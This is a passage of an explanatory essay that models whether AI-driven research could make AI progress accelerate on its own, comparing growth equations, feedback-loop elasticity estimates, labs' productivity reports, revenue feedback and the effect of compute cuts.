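In Ord's family of equations, dC/dt = kC^r, capability becomes infinite at a finite date when r is above 1. Ord doesn't think anyone in the field expects this to happen, and he takes the infinity as a sign that something the model omits must become dominant first. He also shows that capability can grow faster than exponentially without becoming infinite at a finite date. If the pace is proportional to C·ln C, capability grows doubly exponentially, meaning that its logarithm grows exponentially. This could happen if C is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes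 slightly more productive as the others make more discoveries.

Only a narrow range of smooth equations behaves this way, but this behavior becomes the normal case once Ord allows for delay. An AI system has to find an improvement, and the lab has to build it into a successor and put that successor to work. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it stays constant, only finitely many cycles can finish by any given date, and since each adds a finite amount, capability remains finite.

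Suppose the lab in the last column of the table can use its gains to speed up research only once a year. Each year's gain is then 0.002 times the square of its capability at the start of the year. Its capability reaches 411 after five years, instead of becoming infinite. It then reaches 749 after six years, 1,869 after seven and 8,859 after eight, so growth is still faster than exponential.

Capability can become infinite only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Ord gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the computers they are improving. Each doubling of computer speed halves the time they need for the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third takes six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

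Ord finds it very unlikely that generation times could shrink that far. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making process takes decades, and designing better pre-training takes months. An AI system can redesign the software that surrounds a model in seconds, but that is a small part of AI development and would soon stop yielding gains. If the generation time falls to some minimum and each generation still brings the same percentage gain, growth speeds up for a while, settles into a faster exponential, and eventually levels off. A constant tenfold speed-up would still produce as much progress each year as a decade did at the earlier rate.

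*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar limit using a "reproduction number" like the one used for epidemics, defined as the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which research gets harder. When resources are proportional to capability, this number is ε/β. If it is above 1, a small extra gain in capability leads to larger and larger gains. A bigger budget speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number, but no budget can make the extra gain grow by more than a factor of that number per development cycle. If the number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the extra gain grows at most 1.5-fold every six months.

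Burtsev also finds that several labs can sustain an acceleration together when none could alone. Suppose two similar labs each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and improvements borrowed from the other lab add 0.4, for a combined number of 1.1. The copying that lets followers keep up with smaller budgets could therefore also strengthen the feedback for the whole field.

### How strong the research loop is

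*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure whether this feedback would keep AI progress accelerating if the number of researchers and the supply of compute stopped growing. In the paper's main loop, better algorithms produce more capable AI systems, which add to research effort and so lead to better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1 percent. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the loop. If the result is above 1, progress accelerates by itself, but if it is below 1, growth slows unless something outside the loop keeps increasing.

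| Link | Estimate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort to algorithms | Doubling effort eventually doubles efficiency | Both roughly tripled each year |
| Algorithms to capability | Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points | ECI scores of models trained with different amounts of compute |
| Capability to research effort | Each ECI point adds about 9 percent | Anthropic engineers' reports of a fourfold speed-up |

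The first estimate, the ratio ε/β for algorithms, equals 1 here. To keep algorithms improving at a constant percentage rate, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles. Since a doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 ECI points, each point would have to add about 15 percent to research effort. At 9 percent a point, effort rises by only 48 percent for each doubling of efficiency, so the strength of the loop is about 0.56.

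The 9 percent figure is rough. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its programming tool Claude Code in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and engineers surveyed for the system card of another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, said AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9 percent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate.

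They also assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Epoch AI's best guess is ten times, which would mean the same growth in effort produced about twice as much progress. The table shows the strength of the loop recalculated for both rates and for smaller speed-ups. The 1.4-fold and twofold figures come from a METR survey of technical workers.

| Speed-up from AI over 16 ECI points | Algorithms improve threefold a year | Algorithms improve tenfold a year |
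|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 1.18 |

The loop's strength exceeds 1 only when the two highest estimates are combined. That probably overstates it, because making engineers faster doesn't provide more compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries were about a third of the cost of training models. If staff also have a weight of one third in research effort, making them four times as productive raises research effort only 1.6-fold. The loop's strength is then 0.19 with threefold progress and 0.39 with tenfold progress.

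These figures are averages over more than a year of progress, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each ECI point to be rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last nine of the 16 points, the effect of each recent point would already be at their threshold. An average strength of 0.56 is therefore consistent with a self-sustaining acceleration starting soon.

### What the laboratories report

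Most evidence that the loop is getting stronger comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that its researchers now find the systems much more useful, but the figure only measures usage, and the original share may have been tiny. If research inputs grew that fast while algorithms improved at their old rate, the extra compute had a low return.

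Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models released in 2025. Choosing what to try next is closer to the core of research than writing code, so the comparison is stronger evidence that AI can help with more than programming. But the comparison doesn't show how much sooner Anthropic will finish its next model.

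Both companies sell the systems they are assessing, and the fourfold figure depends on employees' judgement of their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study in which AI tools made software developers less productive in early 2025. Models have improved greatly since then, but the result is a reason not to treat heavy use as proof of a benefit.

METR estimates that Anthropic's internal capability score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, which is a more direct measure of progress. But the estimate doesn't show how much of the speed-up was due to AI, because Anthropic's research spending was also growing rapidly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial to measure how much researchers gain from more capable models. They also ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers.

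### Revenue as a second loop

Better AI systems also bring in money, which buys compute for training and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues include this revenue loop in their model, adding its strength to that of the research loop. They note that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and faster at Anthropic, but they haven't yet estimated the revenue loop's strength.

Their other figures allow a rough calculation. The ECI frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year. If better models caused all the revenue growth, each point added about 8 percent to revenue. If spending on training compute rises by the same percentage, the revenue loop has a strength of about 0.5, not counting the extra experiments that the money could buy. Adding the research loop's 0.56 brings the total to just over 1.

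That calculation probably overstates the effect of capability. Many customers are still finding uses for AI that earlier models could already handle, so revenue would have risen for a while even if the models had stopped improving. Investors also supply much of labs' money, according to Cunningham and colleagues. OpenAI's research and development spending rose 2.5-fold in 2025, but spending could grow that fast because investors expect profits later, even if current revenue contributed little. If investors lost confidence, a lab might have to cut its research even while its models were improving.

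The revenue loop is also slow. A company has to win customers, collect or borrow money, and wait for chips. Anthropic, for example, buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Even companies with enough money can't always get compute on schedule. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

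### More capable AI with no more researchers

Cunningham and colleagues use a single number for capability, which doesn't distinguish between AI that can do new kinds of research and AI that does familiar research with less compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates the two, defining capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all and efficiency as how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks. It finds that, with a fixed amount of compute and a fixed human staff, a lasting acceleration requires both capability and efficiency to improve quickly.

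If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit how much research gets done. In Tadepalli's main case, if AI can do half the tasks, research can never exceed about six times what the human staff would achieve without AI, however cheap AI work becomes.

If only capability improves, the lab has no more AI labour than before. Suppose it can run AI equivalent to 1,000 researchers and employs 4,000 people. As AI learns more tasks, the lab can use its AI workers in more places, but it never has more than 5,000 researchers' worth of labour. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so the percentage progress made by a workforce of fixed size keeps slowing. Efficiency gains would let the lab run more AI researchers on the same chips.

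Tadepalli's October paper estimates the return to research effort for both the efficiency of AI labour and the limit that human-only tasks place on research. A return above 1 means that doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles that efficiency or limit.

| | Main estimate | 95 percent interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56 percent |
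| Return on capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85 percent |
| Both | – | – | 49 percent |

For efficiency, he divides the logarithm of annual growth in what a unit of compute can do (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of growth in research staff (about 2.4-fold). For capability, he uses METR's time horizon. He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer, and that research tasks vary in length as METR's tasks do. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work. He counts only the 46 percent of horizon growth that Whitfill and colleagues' model attributes to better algorithms.

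The 49 percent is the share of 200,000 simulations in which both returns were above 1. Tadepalli says it isn't the probability of an explosion. It depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. He is more confident in the finding that the return on efficiency was the lower of the two in 80 percent of simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest did. Faster growth in the time horizon is therefore weak evidence that progress can sustain itself unless AI labour also becomes cheaper.

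Tadepalli's return of 1.07 is close to the return of 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use for research effort, but their loop is well below the threshold. They multiply the return by AI's contribution to research so far, which is limited because people still do much of the work. Tadepalli instead calculates where the trends would lead as AI takes over more tasks. A lab could therefore fail Cunningham and colleagues' test today and pass Tadepalli's later.

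Both results are uncertain, and Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute used for training and experiments. If those inputs limit progress, his conditions aren't enough. His estimate also depends on how he measures research effort. Using Cunningham and colleagues' growth rate of threefold a year, which includes experiment compute, would lower the return on efficiency from 1.07 to 0.84.

An acceleration could also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe training that depends on two kinds of algorithm, only one of which AI can improve. If each kind uses half the compute, reducing one kind's share to zero would only halve the total. AI may be especially good at improving programs whose results a computer can check, so progress could speed up until those programs have little room left for improvement.

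### Budget cuts with feedback

Compute remains an outside input when AI does research, because a lab needs chips to run its AI researchers. In a version of Ord's model where AI does all the research, the amount of AI labour equals the compute supplied, K, multiplied by the efficiency of the AI. Using C for that efficiency gives

dC/dt = aK^ε·C^(1−β+ε).

K is still a separate multiplier, so by the method used for fixed budgets, the time between two levels of capability is proportional to 1/K^ε. If the lab permanently loses a share s of a constant supply of compute, every interval becomes (1 − s)^(−ε) times as long. A 10 percent cut lengthens each interval by 11 percent if ε is 1 and by 5 percent if ε is one half, even if growth is faster than exponential.

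The gap in capability grows much faster than it would without feedback. The table shows the effect of the cut on the lab whose capability would become infinite after five years, with ε = 1.

| Year | Full compute | 10 percent less compute | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 122 | 2 percent |
| 2 | 167 | 156 | 6 percent |
| 3 | 250 | 217 | 13 percent |
| 4 | 500 | 357 | 29 percent |
| 4.5 | 1,000 | 526 | 47 percent |

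With the cut, capability becomes infinite after 5.6 years instead of five. Each milestone takes a ninth longer to reach, so none is delayed by more than 6.7 months. If the lab waited to make the cut until its capability reached 400, only 15 months would remain on the original path, and the delay would be at most about seven weeks. When growth is accelerating, the same percentage cut delays progress less the later it is made.

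A cut has a larger effect if the lab also loses customers because of it. Suppose a lab under the linear law spends all its revenue on research and competes with an identical rival. Both labs' capability initially grows at a continuous rate of 20 percent a year. The lab then permanently moves a tenth of its research budget to other work. In one case, its revenue depends only on its own capability. In the other, customers also compare it with the rival, so a lab 10 percent less capable than its rival earns 10 percent less revenue per point of capability.

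| Years after the cut | Time behind the rival if revenue depends only on the lab's capability | Time behind the rival if customers also compare the two |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 months | 10 months |
| 10 | 1 year | 2.5 years |
| 15 | 1.5 years | 5.3 years |

When revenue depends only on the lab's own capability, the cut makes every interval a ninth longer, as before. When customers compare the two labs, falling behind reduces the budget, which makes the lab fall further behind. After ten years, its capability is growing at 11 percent a year, although it moved only a tenth of its budget. If the rival made the same cut, neither would lose customers to the other, and each would fall behind its original path only by the smaller amounts.

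A rule against using AI systems for research would slow a lab only slightly at first, but the effect would grow. In the first table, the lab under the exponential law reaches 125 after one year with feedback, and 122 if its budget stays fixed and it gets no help from its AI systems. After four years the figures are 500 and 223. A comparison of the lab's progress before and after the first year would therefore badly underestimate the eventual effect.
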